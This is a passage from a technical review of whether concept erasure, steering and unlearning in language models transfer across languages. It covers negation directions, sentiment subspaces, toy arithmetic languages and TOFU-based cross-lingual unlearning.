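### Changing translations

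Brinkmann and colleagues say on the project's web page that removing the multilingual features brings the model's ability to predict grammatical properties close to chance. But the paper's removal experiment tested only the probes, not the model's own predictions.

The evidence about the model itself comes from a translation experiment that increases features instead of removing them. Brinkmann and colleagues picked one multilingual feature each for gender, number and tense by inspecting where it was active. While Llama 3 translated between pairs of languages, they set the feature to a multiple of its highest observed activation. They used English, French, German and Turkish, but didn't test gender in Turkish, which has no grammatical gender. For each setting, Llama 3 translated 64 examples with and without the change. They then fed both translations to the unedited model and checked whether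 the probe labeled them differently.

Changing a single feature was often enough to change the grammar of the translation, for instance from present to past tense, though for some concepts it often wasn't. The labels for other concepts rarely changed. In the German translation of an English sentence about a man greeted by Singapore's deputy prime minister, increasing the feminine feature changed "he" to "she" and also made the deputy prime minister's title feminine.

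This is good evidence that some directions influence grammar in several languages. It is weaker evidence about the features in the removal experiment, because these were hand-picked and Brinkmann and colleagues had to tune the activation for each concept and language, often beyond the range that occurs naturally. Extreme values sometimes made the model repeat a word endlessly. They also noticed that some features with a large effect on a probe had no comparable effect on the text the model produced, so a feature's rank on a probe's list doesn't reliably show whether the model uses it when writing.

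## Sentiment and negation

Sentiment, or whether a text is positive or negative, would be a natural attribute for testing cross-lingual erasure because linear probes detect it easily and labelled reviews and tweets exist in many major languages. A full test could fit an eraser in one language, project the sentiment subspace out of text representations in another, and train a new probe there, as Gonen and colleagues did for gender. It would also need the usual comparisons with an eraser fitted in the second language and with the removal of random directions.

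A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no such test with INLP, SAL, LEACE or any other eraser. Related studies address other properties. *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space* erases the language of the text. Shao and colleagues also test erasure on hate-speech detection in tweets, but what they erase is the demographics of the people who wrote the tweets, not the hostility of the tweets.

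Most of the evidence that languages share a sentiment direction comes from reading or adding one. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) used a sentiment direction to score the opening paragraphs of Harry Potter in English and French. In the middle layers of Pythia-2.8b, the French scores also looked sensible, but the check was informal. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the average vectors of very positive and very negative words and added it to three models as they generated text in 11 languages. A direction pooled over all the languages worked better than an English one in most languages with little training data. They attribute some of the English direction's failures to its being too long for the more compact representations of these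 languages. Erasure by projection doesn't depend on a direction's length, so an English direction that steers badly could still erase well.

### Adding and removing negation in translation

The nearest cross-lingual evidence concerns negation. Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026), in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation*, studied six models from the Gemma 3, Qwen and Llama families in English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. English puts "not" after the auxiliary verb, French wraps "ne" and "pas" around the verb, and Vietnamese and Chinese put a negative word before it. The experiment worked as follows:

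1. Use a language model to write 350 pairs of short sentences in each language. The two sentences in a pair differ only in whether they contain a negation.
2. Record the vector of the verb's first token at one layer. Subtract the affirmative sentence's vector from the negated one's, and average over 150 pairs to get the direction d.
3. Have the model translate other sentences, adding αd to the vector of every token in the source sentence. A positive α should add a negation to the translation and a negative α should remove one. The size of α is 2, 4 or 6, whichever works best on separate sentences.
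4. Count the edit as a success if the translation's polarity changes, its other content survives, and the output is fluent enough and in the right language.

Nguyen and colleagues tested each language's negation direction on all four languages in each of six models. The English direction removed negation from 77–99% of sentences and added it to 48–100%, including sentences in English itself. The smallest model's removal rate on English was 77%. Averaged over pairs of different languages, removal rates ranged from 79.7% to 94.7% across the models, and addition rates from 80.0% to 95.1%. The French direction was the weakest in some cases. In Llama, it removed negation from only 43% of English sentences, 61% of Vietnamese sentences and 49% of Chinese sentences.

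They also tested the English direction in four languages that they had not used to find the directions or choose the layer. The table shows removal rates for three of the models.

| Test language | Source of the direction | Gemma-3-4B, % | Qwen3.5-9B, % | Llama-3.1-8B, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 88.0 | 93.0 | 91.0 |
| French | French | 94.0 | 98.0 | 95.0 |
| Vietnamese | Vietnamese | 95.9 | 93.9 | 74.5 |
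| Chinese | Chinese | 97.9 | 94.5 | 95.8 |
| Russian | English | 99.0 | 96.0 | 91.9 |
| Hindi | English | 93.9 | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| Arabic | English | 97.0 | 95.0 | 94.9 |
| Indonesian | English | 98.0 | 99.0 | 88.5 |

The English direction works about as well in the new languages as each of the first four languages' directions does in its own language. Random directions of the same length removed negation from at most 8% of sentences and never added it. The addition results are therefore more convincing, since a damaged model may drop a "not" but is unlikely to insert one.

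### Why a flipped translation is not erasure

"Removal" in this experiment means subtraction rather than projection. The experiment subtracts the same vector from every token of the source sentence, as Starace and colleagues did with a centroid, so a new probe at that layer could separate negated from affirmative sentences as well as before.

The rest of the model acts like a frozen probe. Subtracting d once would already move the average negated verb to where the average affirmative verb was, and the experiment subtracts it at least twice. The translation can therefore change even though the information about negation is still there.

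Nguyen and colleagues trained probes for negation, but only on unedited vectors. The probes reached 100% accuracy in the middle layers and transferred well between most pairs of languages. They also worked over a wider range of layers than the edits did, so adding d doesn't always control negation in layers where a probe can detect it.

The cosines between two languages' directions range from 0.48 to 0.82, which suggests that projection would transfer much less well. In the earlier example of two tilted directions, a retrained probe would still score between 87% and 96% at those cosines. Erasure may transfer better than this estimate suggests, because each direction comes from only 150 pairs and sampling error makes the directions look less alike than they are.

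In the two larger Gemma models, a single coordinate accounted for 84–93% of the squared length of the directions, which raised the average cosine between languages to 0.96. Without that coordinate, the average was 0.64 in one model and 0.67 in the other. Setting it to zero in the directions changed the success rates by less than one point on average, so the coordinate had almost nothing to do with negation. The uncorrected cosine would therefore have led readers to expect far better transfer of erasure between languages.

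Nguyen and colleagues also found one sparse autoencoder feature in each of three models that controls negation in all four languages, although they chose each feature using only English. The feature in Gemma-3-4B is active mainly on negation words, and subtracting its direction removed negation from 91–96% of sentences. They note that Brinkmann and colleagues had found that languages share few negation features. The two findings are compatible because one shared feature can be enough to control the output even if most other features that affect a probe differ between languages.

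The missing test would need little new work. One could project the English direction out of the French verb vectors, train a new probe on the 150 French pairs used for extraction, and test it on the 100 pairs set aside for evaluation.

### Controls from two English studies

Two sentiment studies from 2026 project out subspaces, but both use only English text, so they can't show whether erasure transfers across languages. Their controls would still be useful in a cross-lingual test.

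In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models encode sentiment differently depending on tone and audience. They used GPT-4o to describe 221 events, each with a good and a bad outcome, in four tones and for four audiences. For each event and style, they subtracted the vector of the negative text from that of the positive one. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference on new events had a cosine of 0.953 to 0.975 with the average on the original events. But this shared direction accounted for only 17–30% of the squared length of a typical individual difference.

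They then removed the shared direction from the differences and averaged what was left for each tone. Four averages differ along at most three directions, which form the tone subspace. They did the same for audience. After removing this subspace, they tested how well the styles could still be told apart on new events. The table shows each score as a percentage of the score without removal. The scores combine three measures of separation.

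| Model | Property | Style subspace removed, % | Label-shuffled subspace removed, % | Random subspace removed, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Tone | 45.6 | 97.2 | 100.0 |
| Llama | Audience | 54.1 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Mistral | Tone | 53.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral | Audience | 64.4 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Gemma | Tone | 50.0 | 98.2 | 100.0 |
| Gemma | Audience | 61.4 | 99.3 | 100.0 |

For the label-shuffled control, Du and colleagues shuffled the style labels among versions of the same event and computed a new subspace in the same way. A cross-lingual test could shuffle the positive and negative labels in English. The biography experiments lacked this kind of control. But Du and colleagues erased style and deliberately kept the shared sentiment direction, so their results don't show how much removing that direction would reduce a new probe's accuracy on sentiment.

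In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed an emotion subspace from two Qwen2.5 models and measured how well the models still classified sentiment. They computed directions for eight emotions, such as joy and anger, from labelled Reddit comments. The eight directions span at most seven dimensions. Removing all seven from one layer lowered accuracy on tweets by more than nine points in both models, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by less than one point.

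The comparison is unequal because the emotion dimensions account for much more of each vector. Removing them changed 4.7% of the squared length in the smaller model and 8.1% in the larger one, compared with 0.8% and 0.35% for random dimensions. Khan and colleagues therefore weakened the emotion removal for each text until it changed the vector as much as random removal did. The last two columns below give the accuracy lost beyond random removal in this matched test and its p-value, corrected for eight comparisons.

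| Model and texts | Loss after full removal, points | Excess loss at matched size, points | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, tweets | 9.33 | 2.39 | 0.002 |
| 3B, tweets | 9.67 | 1.10 | 0.042 |
| 0.5B, film reviews | 1.50 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 3B, film reviews | 4.17 | 0.57 | 0.11 |

The full and matched removals used different samples of film reviews. The matched results are modest evidence that the emotion directions matter for classifying tweets, and weaker evidence that they matter for classifying film reviews.

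However, matching in this way makes the erasure partial. Based on the average sizes on tweets, the matched edit removed only about 41% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 21% in the larger one. A new linear probe can use the difference that remains between the class averages. Enlarging the control instead would keep the erasure complete. It would take about 42 random dimensions in the smaller model and 166 in the larger one to change the vectors as much as full emotion removal does.

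Khan and colleagues measured the models' own answers and did not retrain sentiment probes after the removal. On tweets, the emotion subspace contained 57–59% of the squared length of the difference between the average positive and negative text. If the removal left the rest intact and the assumptions of the tilted example held, a new probe would still score about 90%.

### Why sentiment is harder to compare than gender

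The biography datasets label gender from names and pronouns in every language and use the same two values. Sentiment labels vary much more. They may come from star ratings, readers' judgments or word lists. Researchers also have to decide what to do with neutral cases. Laurent and colleagues kept only words that people rated above 0.8 or below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Khan and colleagues dropped neutral tweets. Stricter cutoffs push the classes further apart, which raises residual decodability even if the angle between two languages' directions stays the same.

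The texts also differ in genre and period. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, compared emotion representations using English Reddit comments, tweets and headlines, Spanish tweets, Italian comments from YouTube and Facebook, Hindi short stories, French texts for children, and German plays from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. They found that the average vectors for each emotion resembled those from a synthetic dataset about as closely in the other languages as in English. But if an eraser fitted on Reddit comments failed on the German plays, the cause could be the language, the genre or the century. *Continuous sentiment scores for literary and multilingual contexts* (2025) points out that fiction often conveys sentiment implicitly, through concrete objects, which is rarer in other genres.

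Topic can cause the same problem within a genre. If negative English reviews are mostly about hotels and negative French reviews are mostly about phones, an eraser fitted on the English reviews partly removes the topic of hotels.

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured how much a sentiment direction depends on the messages used to compute it. They collected 100 pairs of pleased and annoyed messages in each of English, Hausa and Yoruba, covering 25 topics. They repeatedly divided 15 of the topics into two groups, computed a direction from each group and took the cosine between the two directions. When the directions were computed from the last token's vector, the four models' average cosines were 0.74–0.87 for English, 0.59–0.76 for Hausa and 0.10–0.40 for Yoruba. In the model with the lowest Yoruba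 agreement, a probe still classified 62.5% of Yoruba messages correctly, against a chance level of 50%.

An eraser fitted on one half of the Yoruba data would therefore probably fail on the other half. Said and colleagues give a standard formula for how much such unreliability lowers the cosine between two directions. If the halves agree at 0.8 in English and 0.3 in Yoruba, two directions that are really identical would have an expected cosine of about 0.64. So a failed transfer from English to Yoruba would be weak evidence that the model encodes sentiment differently in the two languages. High agreement can also be misleading. In one model, two halves of the Yoruba data agreed at 0.94 when Said and colleagues averaged the token vectors, but the direction almost exactly matched one that separates long messages from short ones.

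Translating the same texts into every language would hold the topics constant, but translation also changes the direction. In Hausa and Yoruba, the median cosine between directions from native messages and directions from human translations of the English messages was only 0.34. A cross-lingual test could fit an eraser on some English topics, then train new probes on other topics in English, in human translation and in native writing. The English result would show the effect of changing the topics, the translated texts would add the effect of changing the language, and the native texts would add differences in what people write about and how they phrase it. This would need many more than 100 pairs per language.

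## Removing the shared and the language-specific parts separately

An eraser fitted on English removes both what English shares with French and what is specific to English, so its effect in French doesn't show how much the languages share. Removing each part separately tests this more directly. If the encoding is partly shared, removing the shared part should weaken the property in every language, while removing the English-specific part should weaken it only in English. Neither removal has to erase the property completely. In the earlier example of a partly shared encoding, a new probe would still score 81.4% without the shared part and 96.3% without the language-specific part.

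Like Deng and colleagues' study of language-specific features, *LangFIR* (2026) reports selective effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, projecting out two directions specific to a language made text prediction substantially worse only in that language. Removing the English directions, however, changed almost nothing in most layers.

Removing a shared part can break the model. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that matter in English, Chinese and French, and set the top 1% of them to zero. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Probes for sentence structure got worse in all three languages, but because the model was so badly damaged, we can infer little from this about whether the languages share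 the encoding of any particular property.

### Two artificial languages in one small model

In *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, Riemenschneider and Frank avoid some of these difficulties by training tiny models on two artificial languages. Both languages describe addition modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 = 7. An input consists of a task marker, two numbers and an equals sign. Each language has its own tokens for all of these, so nothing in the vocabulary indicates that the languages are related. The languages share only the body of the model, a one-layer transformer whose vectors have 128 numbers.

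The models learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. For each training condition, Riemenschneider and Frank analysed 20 models with different random starting weights, all of which were at least 98% accurate on the remaining pairs in both languages.

A model can add perfectly in both languages without matching their numbers. If one doubles every number, 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 6 + 8 = 14, which is also true. More generally, one can multiply all the numbers by k and shift them by δ:

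(ka + δ) + (kb + δ) = k(a + b) + 2δ.

There are 12,656 such relabellings, and none of the 113 answers stays the same under all of them. Addition alone therefore can't establish which token in the second language means seven. Subtraction identifies one answer, zero, because a − a is zero under every relabelling. Choosing the larger of two numbers depends on their order, so including that task identifies every answer.

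The table shows how closely the vectors for matching answers align across the languages, averaged over all 113 answers. The last two columns give the accuracy of a frozen probe trained to detect a particular answer in one language and tested in the other. Chance accuracy is 50%.

| Training tasks | Answers fixed by the tasks | Cosine between matching answers | Probe for answer 0, % | Probe for answer 1, % |
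|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | None | 0.02 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| Addition, taught as two tasks | None | 0.00 | 49.3 | 51.8 |
| Subtraction | 0 | −0.01 | 84.3 | 50.2 |
| Addition and subtraction | 0 | 0.04 | 85.7 | 50.5 |
| Addition and larger number | All | 0.84 | 75.9 | 73.5 |

Probes transfer for the answers that the tasks fix and stay at chance for the others. Teaching addition as two tasks has no such effect, so extra training isn't the reason. Riemenschneider and Frank also changed the architecture so that each number used the same parameters as an input and as an answer. This rules out the shift δ and so fixes zero. In these models, trained only on addition, the second language's output tokens gave the correct answer for 85.6% of sums equal to zero and 1.3% of the others.

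### Removing the answer subspace

Riemenschneider and Frank then tested whether the languages rely on the same directions:

1. Take the vector at the equals sign and average it over all training sums with the same answer. This gives 113 averages per language.
2. Find the eight directions along which these averages vary most. They chose eight because the averages vary mainly along eight to ten directions.
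3. Remove these directions while the model answers questions in the language being tested.
4. Measure how far its accuracy falls on pairs it hasn't seen.

If the columns of B are the eight directions and μ is the average vector of the tested language, the edit is

x′ = x − BBᵀ(x − μ).

The edit removes the differences between answers along the eight directions but keeps the language's average position. The table shows the average drop in addition accuracy across 20 models, in percentage points. The edit was applied either before the feed-forward layer or at the final vector.

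| Subspace removed | Addition only, before feed-forward | Addition only, final vector | Addition and larger number, before feed-forward | Addition and larger number, final vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 95.8 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Other language | 92.8 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| Independently trained model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 11.4 | 22.9 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.0 | 23.4 |

In the addition-only models, removing the other language's subspace from the final vector reduces accuracy to about 1%, which is chance level with 113 possible answers. The other three training conditions give similar results.

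The model in the independent-model control also adds correctly, but removing its directions from the addition-only models lowers their scores by only 0.1 points. The damage from removing the other language's directions therefore can't be due merely to their coming from a model that has learned addition. The two languages must have come to share directions through joint training.

This control is not much stricter than the random one, though. Overlap is the average cosine of the angles between two subspaces, so identical subspaces have an overlap of 1. The subspaces for the two languages in an addition-only model have an overlap of 0.944. Subspaces from independently trained models have an overlap of 0.216, almost the same as the 0.211 for random subspaces. Unlike the high-variance control in *Beyond Accuracy*, neither control removes other directions along which the tested model's own vectors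 vary strongly. That matters less here, because the vector at the equals sign has little to carry except the answer.

The experiment doesn't remove a language-specific part by itself. Comparing the first two rows tests for one indirectly, since a language's own subspace also contains anything the other language lacks. Before the feed-forward layer, removing that subspace lowers accuracy by an extra 3 points in the addition-only models, which suggests a small language-specific part. At the final vector, either removal already reduces accuracy to chance, so the comparison could miss a larger language-specific part.

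### One subspace, two codes

The addition-only models show that two languages can use nearly the same subspace but encode answers differently within it. Their subspaces overlap by 0.944, but the cosine between matching answers is only 0.02. Removing the shared subspace therefore makes the answers unreadable in both languages, even though a probe trained on one language would misread the other.

The misreadings can be very regular. Of the 20 subtraction-only models, 11 matched zero correctly in both directions, and the other nine did so in only one. In the direction that failed, about 95% of the equations with answer zero gave the same wrong number with the second language's tokens.

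This result is the reverse of the biography experiment, where gender probes transferred but gender removal mostly didn't. It is consistent with the condition for complete transfer, which doesn't depend on where each class lies within the subspace. Two classes can only swap places, but 113 answers can be arranged in many ways in an eight-dimensional subspace. Overlap between two languages' gender subspaces therefore doesn't prove that the languages encode gender the same way within them either.

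### Removing facts in seven language variants

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, removed the shared and language-specific parts separately from large language models. They removed facts rather than an attribute, and edited the weights rather than the representations.

The facts come from *TOFU*, a benchmark by Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024). They used GPT-4 to generate 20 question-answer pairs about each of 200 fictional authors. Researchers train a model on all 200 authors, then try to make it forget some of them, here 20. Lizzo and Heck translated the questions into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and added romanised versions of the Hindi and Chinese. They tested three Mistral models, three Llama models and Aya 23, but evaluated only Aya 23 on all seven variants.

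Their method is UNLEARN, from Lizzo and Heck's *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2024):

1. Start from random weights and train one layer at a time on the knowledge to be removed, with the other layers frozen. Restricting each layer to a low-rank matrix gives a small subspace of weights for that knowledge.
2. Subtract from these directions whatever they have in common with the directions for related knowledge.
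3. Rebuild the matrices from what remains and subtract them from the original model's weights.

The second step makes separate removal possible. When Lizzo and Heck removed grade-school word problems from Llama 2 70B without it, the arithmetic score also fell, from 0.991 to 0.633. With the second step, it fell only to 0.956. When they instead removed arithmetic while protecting word problems, there was so little left to remove that the arithmetic score fell only to 0.825. They suggest that the arithmetic subspace lies inside the one for word problems. By the same logic, a language whose subspace lay entirely inside the shared one would have no language-specific part to remove.

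### What the forgetting score measures

TOFU's forgetting score is based on the ratio between the probabilities a model assigns to five wrong answers to a question and to a paraphrase of the right one. A statistical test compares these ratios for the edited model with those for a model that was never trained on the 20 authors. If the p-value is above 0.1, the edit counts as successful. A separate utility score combines nine measures of performance on other questions. Lizzo and Heck describe the test as a comparison with the original model, but a high p-value would then mean that nothing had changed. Their later paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), gives TOFU's definition.

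The p-value is a poor measure of how much of the effect carries over. The test depends on the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 100 points if they don't overlap. With 400 questions per model, a p-value of 0.1 corresponds to a gap of about 8.7 points. The table converts the published p-values for Llama 3 into approximate gaps.

| Test language | Gap before unlearning, points | Gap after unlearning in English (p) | Gap after unlearning in Hindi (p) |
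|---|---|---|---|
| English | 29.3 | 7.2 (0.257) | 13.3 (0.002) |
| Spanish | 27.0 | 7.6 (0.197) | 16.4 (0.00004) |
| Italian | 30.7 | 7.2 (0.249) | 19.1 (0.0000009) |
| Hindi | 30.7 | 9.9 (0.040) | 8.0 (0.154) |
| Romanised Hindi | 25.6 | 7.8 (0.174) | 8.8 (0.090) |

Unlearning in English reduces the gap in Hindi by about two thirds, from 30.7 to 9.9 points, though this still counts as a failure to transfer under the benchmark's rule. Unlearning in Hindi transfers less well, closing between 38% and 55% of the gap in the three European languages. Some of the change may come from general damage to the model, since unlearning in English also lowers Llama 3's utility in Hindi from 0.41 to 0.28.

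Small differences between these values mean little. For Mixtral after unlearning in English, Lizzo and Heck report a p-value of 0.334 in one table and 0.215 in another. They also give two values for the unedited Llama 3 in English, and the one not used here would raise its initial gap from 29 to about 35 points.

Script matters as well as language. In Aya 23, unlearning in English passes the test in romanised Hindi (p = 0.149) but not in Hindi script (p = 0.040). Likewise, it passes in Chinese written in pinyin (p = 0.153) but not in characters (p = 0.046). Poor translation probably isn't the cause, because unlearning transfers better to romanised Hindi even though those examples had slightly more errors. In Lizzo and Heck's checks, bilingual reviewers approved 94.25% of the romanised Hindi examples and 96.5% of those in native script. Part of what looks specific to Hindi may therefore be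 due to its script.

Transfer also depends on the method. FLAT, which fine-tunes the model on the facts to be forgotten, came close to passing in English in Llama 3, with a gap of about 9 points. In Spanish, it reduced the gap only from 27.0 to 26.4 points, while UNLEARN reduced it to 7.6. Both methods were tested on the same model and facts, so FLAT's failure to transfer isn't evidence that the two languages store the facts separately.

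As with pooled erasers, unlearning in several languages at once should help if the encoding is partly shared. Unlearning in any other single language or script did not make Llama 4 pass the test in Hindi, but unlearning in all of them together did. The gap was only slightly smaller, at 8.4 points compared with 8.9 for English alone, and unlearning in Hindi itself brought it to 7.7. Lizzo and Heck say that pooling helped for every held-out language, but in their figures for Aya 23 in Spanish, pooling did worse than English alone, with p-values of 0.165 and 0.248 respectively.

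### The shared part and the remainders

Lizzo and Heck treated the overlap between all the languages' weight subspaces as the shared part. The language-specific part is the portion of each language's subspace perpendicular to this overlap. They removed the two parts separately and plotted the results without listing the values.

Removing the shared part made the model pass the forgetting test in every language, and its utility stayed high. Removing one language's specific part made it pass in that language only, with a modest loss of utility there. In the other languages, the model kept nearly all its utility and showed little or no forgetting. We would expect these results if the encoding were partly shared across languages.

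The second result is stronger than that prediction. If the shared part holds most of a fact, removing the small remainder should weaken the fact slightly, as in the probe example, rather than stop the model from producing it. The model may need both parts to answer, perhaps using the shared part to retrieve the fact and the remainder to express it in Hindi. Removing either part would then stop the model from answering, even though a new probe might still find the fact in the part that was left.

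General damage is a less likely explanation. Gradient ascent, another method in the comparison, reduced Llama 3's utility to zero and still failed the forgetting test in English (p ≈ 10⁻²²), so a broken model doesn't automatically pass. The selective effect of removing the remainders also suggests that the edits do more than disrupt the model. Removing random weight subspaces of the same size would show how much of each effect is due to the size of the edit, but Lizzo and Heck compare the two removals only with each other.

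### How far the two studies can be compared

Riemenschneider and Frank's one-layer models learn only arithmetic, in two languages that describe exactly the same facts. This makes it possible to explain why the languages align or fail to align, but text in natural languages contains many other clues, such as shared words, names and translated passages. Riemenschneider and Frank treat relations between things as one of several sources of alignment.

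Lizzo and Heck work with natural languages, but they remove subspaces of the model's weights. Two languages could use the same weights and still have different gender directions in their representations, so these results don't predict whether LEACE fitted on English would work in Hindi. The facts they remove are also unusual because the models learned them by fine-tuning on invented authors. Lizzo and Heck caution that models may represent personal information from their original training differently.

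Both studies measure the model's answers and don't test whether a new probe can recover the information. Lizzo and Heck argue in their later paper that passing a forgetting test doesn't establish that the information is gone, because another language or a deliberate attack may still bring it out. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) also shows that TOFU's result can change considerably depending on whether one scores the original wording of the correct answer or a paraphrase.

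A version with probes could use biographies in several languages. Researchers would compute the difference between the average vectors for women and men in each language. The average of these differences would be the common direction, and what remains of each language's difference would be its specific part. They would remove one part at a time, then train a new gender probe in every language. To rule out sampling error, they would check that the specific directions reappear in a second set of biographies.
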